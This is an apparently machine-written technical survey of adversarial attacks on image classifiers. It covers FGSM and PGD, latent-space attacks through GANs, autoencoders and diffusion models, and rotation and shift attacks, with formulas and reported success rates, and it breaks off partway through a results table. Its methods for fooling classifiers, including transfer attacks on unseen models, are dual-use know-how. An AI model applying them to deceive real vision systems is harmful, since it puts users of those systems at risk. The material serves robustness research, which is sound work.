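# Manifold-based and semantic transformation attacks on image classifiers

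## Additive perturbations, image manifolds and image transformations

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier gets it wrong although its true label has not changed. Most research on the subject concerns additive perturbations, which are faint patterns of numbers added to the pixels. A manifold-based attack instead replaces the image with a nearby one that a generative model (a network that turns a short vector into an image) could have produced. A semantic transformation attack applies a change that people have a word for, such as a rotation, a shift of hue or a layer of fog, and searches for the setting that does the most harm. Both attacks borrow their formal set-up from the work on additive perturbations and are easiest to define by comparison with it.

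### The additive threat model

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each possible label. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ measures how badly that output fits the true label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. This loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss over many labelled images, whereas an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

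A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows of the classifier. In the additive threat model the attacker picks a pattern $d$ and solves

$$\max_{\|d\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+d), y),$$

where every value of $x+d$ must also stay between 0 and 1. The number $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget, and the norm decides how to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value; the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole pattern. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, fixes the customary budgets. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists them: 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes), and 4/255 in L-infinity for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

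*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why such tiny changes matter. Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. If the attacker changes every value by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. For an ImageNet picture at the usual size, which has 150,528 values, a budget of 0.01 changes the sum as much as moving about 1,500 values of average weight across their full range from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions to the sum cancel on average. Goodfellow et al. argue that deep networks are linear enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

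### Finding the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

The same paper turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Backpropagation, the procedure that tells a trainer how the loss responds to each parameter, can equally tell an attacker how the loss responds to each pixel. FGSM keeps only the sign of each response and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$d = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

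For a two-class linear classifier, no perturbation within the L-infinity budget does more harm than the one FGSM produces. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the most harmful perturbation, because it assumes that the slope at $x$ holds across the whole allowed box. The approximation is often good enough to fool the network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an undefended network on 89.4% of images with a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits easily.

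Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each one. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign. Then comes the projection: any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back into range. The attacker repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

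$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale), so the search can reach the limit of the allowed perturbation and continue along it. The method has changed little since. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, defaults to the same budget and step size but uses 100 steps.

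PGD can get stuck because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box. People came to trust it after Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached, though far apart, all had much the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do noticeably better. The conjecture concerns the additive box and is based on experiments with small images, so it may not hold for other ways of altering a picture.

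### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If PGD solves the attacker's problem well enough, a defender can put it inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d \in S} L(f_\theta(x+d), y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that each training image gives way to its attacked version, made afresh against the current state of the network. It is not obvious that this works, because the worst $d$ shifts whenever $\theta$ does. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, covers the point for smooth functions: the gradient computed at the worst-case $d$ is a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but in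 their experiments the worst-case loss fell steadily all the same.

The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on them. Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, a network trained this way learns only the narrow family of patterns that FGSM produces, and PGD still breaks it. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. That is real progress over the decade, though the model's clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of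 the best ordinary classifier.

All of these numbers apply only to $S$. If the loss really is low for every $d$ in $S$, nothing in $S$ will fool the classifier, but images outside $S$ may still fool it. Mądry and colleagues chose the L-infinity box as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and left better notions of perceptual similarity to future work.

### Where pixel norms and eyesight disagree

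In an image of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes alternating between black (0) and white (1), a sideways shift of one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, provided the pattern continues at the edge. Every value changes by 1, which is the largest change possible and about 32 times the customary L-infinity budget of 8/255. On a 32 by 32 colour image, the L2 distance is about 55, against a budget of 0.5. Yet a person shown the two images one after the other would struggle to tell them apart.

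Brightening a mid-toned photograph by adding 0.1 to every value is a mild adjustment, but it is about three times the L-infinity budget and eleven times the L2 budget. The stripes are an extreme case, since a one-pixel shift leaves the smooth areas of an ordinary photograph nearly unchanged. But the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change, so one sharp edge anywhere in the picture is enough to exceed the budget.

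Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) state in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that closeness in an Lp norm is sufficient for two images to look alike if the budget is small enough, but not necessary. The budget must be small because, as Mądry and colleagues remarked, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. A small distance in norm can also correspond to an obvious change, as with blurring, which moves an image only a little in L2 but which people notice at once.

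That last example comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, who proposed a replacement called LPIPS, for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. To compare two images, one runs both through a network already trained on some visual task and records the activations at several layers. At each position in each layer one scales the list of activations to unit length, multiplies each channel by a weight, and takes the squared distance between the two lists. LPIPS is the average of these distances over positions, summed over layers:

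$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0,hw}) \big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled list at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are that layer's height and width. The channel weights $w_l$ come from fitting the measure to human judgements.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 such judgements, most of them about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. On this scoring, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Three standard networks, before any fitting, agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for L2 distance. The network features therefore close roughly half of the gap between L2 and human consistency, on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. LPIPS is better than a pixel norm but still some way from a model of human vision. Goodfellow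 and colleagues had raised a problem with network features in general years earlier: if an invisible change can greatly alter a network's internal representation, distances in that representation cannot exactly match what people perceive.

### The data manifold and its approximation by a generator

Another way to define which images are "near" $x$ starts from the set of natural images. A grid of random pixel values almost always looks like static rather than a face or a street. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel lists, and according to the manifold hypothesis, this part is roughly a low-dimensional surface. For example, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a widely used set of 698 pictures of one face sculpture. Each picture has 4,096 pixel values, but only three parameters varied between pictures, two for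 the camera position and one for the lighting. All 698 pictures should therefore lie on a three-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Nobody knows how many such controls ordinary photographs have, so researchers estimate the number. The common method measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a data point. On a line it grows in proportion to the distance, on a sheet in proportion to the distance squared, and so on for higher dimensions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to ImageNet pictures with 150,528 values each and estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours were counted.

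Pope and colleagues tested their method on artificial images with ten free controls and recovered about ten dimensions. But *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that estimators of this family underestimate the true dimension by more as it rises, so a successful check at ten is weak support for an estimate of 43. Even on the sculpture, eight estimators gave answers from 3.5 to 25.7. It is reasonable to conclude that images have far fewer dimensions than pixels, but the particular numbers look more like lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer describe the manifold hypothesis itself as still under debate. They also discuss a variant, supported by some evidence, in which each class of image has its own manifold.

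The word "manifold" fits images only loosely. In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension around each of its points, and nobody has shown this of photographs. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) say in a footnote that they mean only that natural images have lower-dimensional representations, which may not meet the mathematical definition. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) says that the field often abuses the term. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves its theorems for data exactly on a manifold, but notes that real images only concentrate near one.

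To compute with the image manifold, attackers use a generative model. A generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a vector of perhaps ten to a few hundred numbers, and returns an image $G(z)$. The images it can return form its range, whose dimension cannot exceed the length of the code. BigGAN, the generator that Pope and colleagues used for their check, produces images of 49,152 values from codes of 128 numbers. To attack a given photograph $x$, the attacker first needs a code for it, either from a second network, the encoder, or from a search for the code whose image is closest to $x$. Lin and colleagues measure closeness in that search by LPIPS plus the mean absolute pixel difference (L1). The reconstruction $G(z)$ is seldom exactly $x$. In the literature, an "on-manifold" attack nearly always means one whose result lies in the range of one particular generator.

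### Three allowed sets

The attacker always tries to raise $L(f(x'), y)$ over the altered images $x'$ that the threat model permits, but the set of permitted images varies between threat models.

| Attack | Altered image | Limit | Numbers the attacker sets (example) | Where the altered images lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $x + d$ | $\|d\| \le \epsilon$ | 3,072 (32 by 32 colour image) | A solid region around $x$ in pixel space |
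| On-manifold | $G(z + u)$ | $\|u\| \le \eta$ | 10 (a small generator of digits) | The range of the generator, near $G(z)$ |
| Transformation | $T(x; t)$ | $t$ within a stated range | 3 (an angle and two shifts) | A surface through $x$ |

The limits are in different currencies. An $\epsilon$ of 8/255 means the same thing for every image and every classifier. An $\eta$ has meaning only relative to one generator's code: Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, allow 0.3 in their latent space and Lin and colleagues train with 0.02 in theirs, and one cannot conclude that the former attack is fifteen times as strong. Transformation limits at least come in units that people understand. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. Their $T$ sends the pixel at $(u, v)$,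 measured from the centre, to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle of rotation, and blends neighbouring pixels when the new position falls between grid points.

With all three settings at zero, $T$ returns $x$ itself. As they vary, the images $T(x;t)$ form a three-dimensional surface in pixel space that passes through $x$ and, as the stripes showed, can leave the additive box after only a small change in the settings. This surface need not be part of the data manifold, even though both are low-dimensional and consist of recognisable pictures. For example, rotating a photograph leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues fill with black, and cameras do not produce photographs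 with black corners. Additive changes can leave the manifold too. In the sculpture example, moving the lamp changes the shadows and stays on the manifold of those pictures, but adding 0.1 to every pixel brightens the shadows along with everything else, which no position of the lamp would do.

The two surfaces can coincide if the data is built that way. Stutz and colleagues built such a synthetic dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction. The latent code in FONTS consists of the transformation settings, the typeface and the letter, so changing the angle within that range gives another image that the same process could have produced. For photographs, the relation between $T(x;t)$ and the manifold has to be worked out separately for each transformation. The additive definition doesn't determine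 whether $x+d$ lies on the manifold, so this has to be tested by experiment.

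## Attacks that search a generative model's latent space

To attack a photograph through a generator, the attacker finds a latent code for it, changes the code to raise the classifier's loss, decodes the new code into an image, and runs the classifier on that image. Published attacks differ mainly in how they search for the new code, what they need to know about the classifier, and how they keep the picture recognisable.

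### Finding a code for the photograph

Lin and colleagues find the code by search. Their generator is StyleGAN, which has two stages: one network turns a random code $z$ into a "style code" $w$, and a second network $g$ turns $w$ into an image. They skip the first stage and search over $w$ directly, because $g$ is less curved and so easier to invert. For each photograph $x$ they solve

$$w_x = \arg\min_w \; \mathrm{LPIPS}(g(w), x) + \|g(w) - x\|_1.$$

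This requires a separate gradient search for every photograph. An encoder is faster because it produces a code in one pass. Stutz and colleagues get theirs from a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder (an encoder and a decoder trained together to compress and restore images) with an extra network that learns to tell the decoder's output from real images, which pushes the decoder towards realistic ones. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained the generator first and then the encoder. They trained the encoder so that decoding its code for a real image would give that image back, and encoding a generated image would recover the code that produced it.

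### Moving the code

Once the attacker has a code $z$, the problem is the additive one with the perturbation moved to the other end of the generator:

$$\max_{\|u\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f(G(z+u)), y).$$

Lin and colleagues call the one-step version OM-FGSM and the repeated version OM-PGD, where OM stands for "on-manifold". In each round of OM-PGD the attacker decodes the current code, backpropagates the loss through the classifier and then on through the generator, and takes an ordinary PGD step on the code, with $\eta$ as the limit:

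$$u^{t+1} = \Pi_\eta\big(u^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J^\top \nabla_x L)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. Lin and colleagues use 5 rounds when they train on these attacks and 50 when they test. Stutz and colleagues use up to 40 rounds of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each number, and stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes.

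The factor $J^\top$ is the only real difference from PGD, and a two-pixel generator shows its effect. Let $G(z) = (z, 5z)$, so that $J$ is the column $(1, 5)$, and suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is $(5, -1)$. An additive attacker with budget $\epsilon$ raises the first pixel by $\epsilon$, lowers the second by $\epsilon$, and increases the loss by $6\epsilon$. The latent attacker's gradient is $1 \times 5 + 5 \times (-1) = 0$, so a small change in $z$ leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The classifier's weakness lies in a direction that the generator cannot produce. This may be part of why Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples much harder to obtain than additive ones.

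### What a latent budget allows in pixels

With the same generator and a budget $\eta$ of 0.02, the first pixel can move by 0.02 and the second by 0.1, which is about three times the customary L-infinity budget of 8/255. Rescaling the code by a factor of ten gives $G'(z) = (10z, 50z)$, which produces exactly the same images, but a budget of 0.02 now lets the second pixel move from 0 to 1. A latent budget therefore does not correspond to a fixed change in pixel values. In a real generator, $J$ also changes from code to code, so the same $\eta$ can allow a faint change to one photograph and an obvious change to another.

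In practice people choose the budget by looking at the results. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) set the budget at 1 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet, based on the quality of the generated images. They also warn that the attacked image can lie far from the original in pixel distance.

Stutz and colleagues also limit where the code can end up, keeping each of its ten numbers between −2 and 2. Their decoders learned from codes drawn from a normal distribution, in which each number falls outside this range only about 5% of the time, so there is little reason to trust the images they produce from codes beyond it.

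### Why some attacks use one generator per class

A latent perturbation can change an image's true label, which a tiny additive perturbation is too small to do. If one generator covers all ten digits, for example, moving through its latent space can turn a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then outputs "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore require that the true label $y$ remain the most probable one for the altered image under the real data distribution. Because nobody can compute that probability for real data, they instead train a separate VAE-GAN for each class. The decoder for fives is trained only on fives, so changing its latent code should produce another five.

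With $\eta$ at 0.3, the attacks made understandable changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, or changing the boldness of a letter. But a class-specific decoder can still produce a poor example of its class. Stutz and colleagues point to a misshapen "A" that is not strictly on the true manifold, and note that their VAE-GANs clearly limit the quality of the face images. Xiao and colleagues also try to preserve the class, but they use a conditional generator, a single network that takes the label as an extra input. With either method, only people looking at the images can confirm that the label still applies.

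### When the reconstruction is not the photograph

The difference between the attacked image and the photograph has two parts:

$$G(z+u) - x = \big[G(z) - x\big] + \big[G(z+u) - G(z)\big].$$

Inversion error, the difference between an image and its reconstruction, is present before the attack begins and can be large even for a modern autoencoder. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) passed unattacked photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. By their own measure, reconstruction alone had an attack success rate of 10.2%, averaged over several classifiers. The pixel error they report (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.98 decibels) corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 13/255, which is more than an additive attack is normally allowed to change any pixel. Counting only images whose reconstructions the classifier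 still gets right avoids crediting the attack with failures that reconstruction caused.

Lin and colleagues kept reconstruction error out of their measurements by replacing every photograph in their dataset with its StyleGAN reconstruction, 69,480 for training and 7,200 for testing. They called the result On-Manifold ImageNet. Any change in the classifier's output is then caused by the attack. However, the main experiments use StyleGAN's versions of ten broad ImageNet classes.

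Another option is to send less of the image through the autoencoder. Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021), in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, first split the photograph into a coarse part and three bands of fine detail. They pass only the detail through the encoder and decoder, then recombine it with the unchanged coarse part. This confines reconstruction errors to fine detail, where people are least likely to notice them. With full access to the classifier and $\eta$ at 0.3, they fooled five ImageNet networks on 91.0% to 99.9% of 1,000 photographs. Ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255 had success rates of 96.0% to 99.4% on the same networks, so the argument for the latent version depends on how the images look. Both sets of percentages are out of all 1,000 photographs, including any that the network misclassified before the attack.

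### Searching without gradients

Unlike OM-PGD, which needs the classifier's gradients, the attack by Zhao and colleagues needs only its predictions. It encodes the image, draws 5,000 random codes within a small distance of the image's code, decodes them, and runs the classifier on each decoded image. If no prediction changes, it widens the range by 0.01 and draws again. Otherwise, of the codes that changed the prediction, it keeps the one closest to the original. A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it by repeated halving, which cut the running time by a factor of four with similar results.

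This search looks for the smallest move in latent space that changes the classifier's prediction, whereas OM-PGD looks for the most harmful move within a fixed limit. Because the search samples at random, the distance it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. Zhao and colleagues treat that distance as a measure of robustness. On MNIST, LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy, needed visibly larger changes than a random forest with 90.45%. The images also give some idea of what the classifier relies on. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 was enough for LeNet to classify it as a 3.

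Their definition of success, however, requires only that the classifier's answer change, whatever the true label is. One of their classifiers, which separates churches from towers, is right 71.3% of the time, so for more than a quarter of photographs a changed answer could be a correction. One of the edits that changed the answer from "church" to "tower" also turned a tree into a tower.

Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *ManiGen*, also assume that the attacker learns only whether the classifier is right or wrong, but they use the generative model differently. They perturb the pixels to change the image as little as possible while changing the autoencoder's reconstruction of it a lot. The gradients come from the autoencoder, which the attacker owns. They guess that a small visible change with a large effect on the reconstruction has probably also altered whatever the classifier depends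 on.

On 384 images from each dataset, ManiGen reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 1.5% on STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a search along the manifold, but it is more accurately an additive attack that gets its directions from a generative model. It outputs $x + d$ with no constraint on $d$, so the image can fall outside the autoencoder's range. Some of the attacked digits have visible specks of noise.

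### Starting from no photograph at all

An attacker with a good generator does not need to start from a photograph. For example, someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can make a new sign with a different size and font, as long as people still see a stop sign. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to motivate unrestricted adversarial examples, which it defines as realistic images on which the classifier and human judgement disagree. This broad definition includes every additive adversarial example and every ordinary classification mistake.

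Their generator $g(z, y)$ takes a code and a label. It is an auxiliary classifier GAN, which means that a second classifier $c$ trained alongside it to recognise the labels of real and generated images. The attacker picks a source label $y$ and a wrong answer $t$, draws a random code $z^0$ of length $m$, and minimises

$$-\log f(t \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i} \max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y)).$$

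The first term pushes the target classifier $f$ towards the wrong answer. The second penalises codes that are far from the random start. Since there is no original photograph to stay close to, this term serves to vary the results. Without it, the search might end at the same image for a class every time. The third term keeps the auxiliary classifier's prediction at $y$, using that classifier as a rough stand-in for a human viewer.

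According to *AT-GAN* (2019), which restates the method, agreement from the auxiliary classifier does not guarantee that an image looks realistic to a person. Song and colleagues therefore had five crowd workers label each image and took the majority answer. The same procedure gave the right label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits.

Song and colleagues then attacked two MNIST classifiers that came with certificates, which are proofs that no additive perturbation of up to 0.1 could fool them on more than 35.0% and 5.8% of images respectively. For each digit, they generated 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong. The workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other, but in only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant as a 1. These percentages measure how many of the fooling images were legitimate, not how often a search succeeds. Song and colleagues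 acknowledge that the proofs remain valid, because a newly generated digit is not a small perturbation of an existing one. The experiment shows that a certificate against small additive perturbations gives little protection against an attacker who isn't confined to them.

### A flat approximation of the manifold

Xiao and colleagues offer a way round both the inversion error and the arbitrary budget. They replace the generator with linear algebra. For each class they compute the covariance matrix of the training images, which records how pixel values vary together, and take its top eigenvectors. These are the directions in pixel space along which images of the class differ most. Stacking them as the rows of a matrix $A_y$, the attacker solves

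$$\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(f(x + A_y^\top v), y).$$

The search starts from the photograph itself, so no inversion is needed. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, the change to the image has the same L2 length as $v$, so a budget of 0.5 means the same as it does in the additive threat model. Ordinary PGD can solve the problem. Swapping in the bottom eigenvectors gives an off-manifold attack of equal size, which allows a cleaner comparison than any generator-based attack does.

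The approximation is crude because natural images, if they lie on a surface at all, lie on a curved one, and a flat sheet through $x$ soon diverges from it. Moving along an eigenvector gradually overlays a faint pattern on the image, rather than changing something like the camera's position. The sheet also has too many dimensions. Xiao and colleagues use between 500 and 3,000 directions on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. That is far more than the few dozen dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for the larger images of ImageNet, and with 3,000 directions the attack is nearly the same as PGD.

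### Perturbing the latents of a diffusion model

Most recent work uses diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed space. An encoder shrinks the image to a grid of latent values, the model removes noise from that grid, and a decoder turns the cleaned grid into pixels. An attacker can therefore change the clean latent grid or intervene partway through the noise removal.

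DiffAttack, the usual baseline, intervenes partway. As *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes it, the attacker first runs the noise removal in reverse to find a noisy latent from which the model would recover the photograph. This is called DDIM inversion, after the sampling scheme it reverses. The attacker then adds a perturbation to the noisy latent and lets the model clean it up. With $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's estimate of the noise and $C$ for a text caption, each cleaning step is

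$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, C),$$

where the noise schedule fixes $a_t$ and $b_t$. The classifier's loss on the decoded image flows back through all of these steps to the perturbation. DiffAttack adds two further terms. One disturbs the model's cross-attention, which ties regions of the image to words of the caption, and the other preserves its self-attention, which ties regions to one another and so holds the layout together.

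The other attacks also have diffusion versions. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) summarises AdvDiff, which uses gradients for the target class to steer the generation itself, much as in the work of Song and colleagues.

Backpropagating through many cleaning steps takes a lot of memory, because the computer must store the intermediate results of each step. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, avoid this by running two copies of the latent side by side. Each copy takes its noise estimate from the other, which makes every step exactly reversible, so the computer can reconstruct earlier states instead of storing them. In their test, this cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes and let them perturb the latent at step 20 of 50, whereas earlier attacks often stopped a tenth of the way through. They use the name of the true class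 as the caption, which nudges the cleaned image towards its correct label.

Pan and colleagues also restrict which part of the latent the attack can change. A wavelet transform splits the noisy latent into coarse structure and fine detail, and the attack perturbs only the coarse part. There is no explicit $\eta$, but a penalty on LPIPS distance discourages visible changes, and because the attack takes 20 steps of 0.01, each coarse value stays within 0.2 of where it started. Pan and colleagues argue that coarse changes transfer better to other classifiers, but in their ablation the restriction lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%. It also reduced LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, so the images stayed closer to the originals.

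Shaar and colleagues leave out the noise removal and use only the encoder and decoder. They encode the photograph, take 150 gradient steps on the clean latent grid and decode the result. At each step they average the loss over four random resizings and crops so that the attack survives different classifiers' preprocessing. They blur the latent perturbation every tenth step to suppress artefacts. They impose a pixel limit of 16/255 only through a penalty, so the attack can exceed it. The error they report for the finished images corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20/255, which is above that limit.

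### Measuring transfer to unseen classifiers

Both 2026 papers are about transfer. The attacker uses full access to one classifier, the surrogate, to make adversarial images, then tries them on other classifiers. The success rate is the share of images that these other classifiers get wrong. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and eleven classifiers: convolutional networks, transformers, and MLP-Mixers, which are built from fully connected layers. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over the ten classifiers other than the surrogate.

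| Surrogate | IDATA | ACA | DiffAdvMAP | DiffAttack | VENOM | PI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 62.7 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 55.6 | 48.7 |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 37.6 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 32.6 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 65.0 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 61.2 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Mixer-B (MLP) | 56.6 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 25.4 |

PI-FGSM is an additive attack, and the rest use diffusion models. Pan and colleagues report higher averages for Inception-v3, such as 43.0% for IDATA, but those include the surrogate itself. The row above excludes the surrogate, as the other rows do. All the figures also include photographs that the classifiers misclassify without any attack, 10.6% on average.

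IDATA has the highest success rate in every row, but by less than two points. Its advantage is clearer in image quality. ACA, the closest competitor on three of the four surrogates counting near-ties, has an LPIPS distance of about 0.38, against about 0.13 for IDATA. The choice of surrogate and whether the target belongs to the same model family both matter far more than the choice of diffusion attack. Images made against Mixer-B fool the larger Mixer-L 85.5% of the time and the other nine classifiers 53% of the time on average.

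Adversarial training on additive perturbations did not protect the target networks. Images made against Mixer-B fooled four adversarially trained Inception-type networks 62.8% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary Inception-v3 (60.6%). Pan and colleagues do not report the four networks' error rate on clean photographs, so some of the 62.8% may be mistakes the networks would have made without the attack.

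Shaar and colleagues report much higher rates, averaging 89.9%, 92.4% and 98.4% with ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as surrogates. These averages again include the surrogate, but excluding it lowers them by at most slightly more than one percentage point. The attack also worked on transformers, which are usually hard to fool using a convolutional surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images, versus 49.5% for the best pixel-based attack tested.

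However, the latent attack's images often look modified. Eight people judged whether individual images were original or modified. They labeled clean photographs as original 91.5% of the time, DiffAttack's images 57.0% of the time, and the latent attack's images only 19.0% of the time, about the same as a pixel-based attack's (19.2%). Shaar and colleagues stress that the group was small, but the 38-point gap between DiffAttack and the latent attack is unlikely to be due to chance. Stable Diffusion's decoder produced all of the latent attack's images, so images within a generator's range evidently don't always look natural. One likely reason is the size of the latent code, which holds 4,096 numbers for a 256-by-256-pixel image, compared with ten in the digit generators of Stutz and colleagues. With so many numbers to vary, the attack can make the decoder produce many images that no camera would.

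Success rates for the same attack can differ widely between papers. Two teams ran DiffAttack from a ResNet-50 surrogate against MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16. Pan and colleagues measured success rates of 77.1%, 69.0% and 51.2%, while Shaar and colleagues measured 51.5%, 47.0% and 29.4%. The gap is more than 20 points on every target, ten times the margin by which IDATA leads the table in its own paper. Differences in the photographs, the preprocessing, the trained weights or the attack's settings could each contribute. The newest target design in either study is ConvNeXt, from 2022, so neither study measures how well these attacks transfer to the vision systems of 2026.

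## Attacks that rotate, shift or warp the image

An attacker can rotate and shift a photograph by adjusting only three numbers, without a generator or the classifier's gradients. The diffusion attacks of 2026, by contrast, adjust thousands of latent numbers through a large network. Engstrom and colleagues look for the angle $\theta$ and the shifts $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ that maximise the loss $L(f(T(x; \delta u, \delta v, \theta)), y)$, where $T$ rotates the image about its centre and then shifts it. They allow rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide.

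### Three ways to search three numbers

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching for the horizontal shift, vertical shift and angle that fool a classifier. The gradient search backpropagates the loss to these three settings and takes 200 steps from a random start, with each step 1% of the allowed range. "Worst of 10" draws ten random combinations of settings and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. The grid search tries all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. Only the gradient search requires access to the classifier's internals. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ordinary networks of the time under each search.

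| Dataset | Unaltered | One random setting | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
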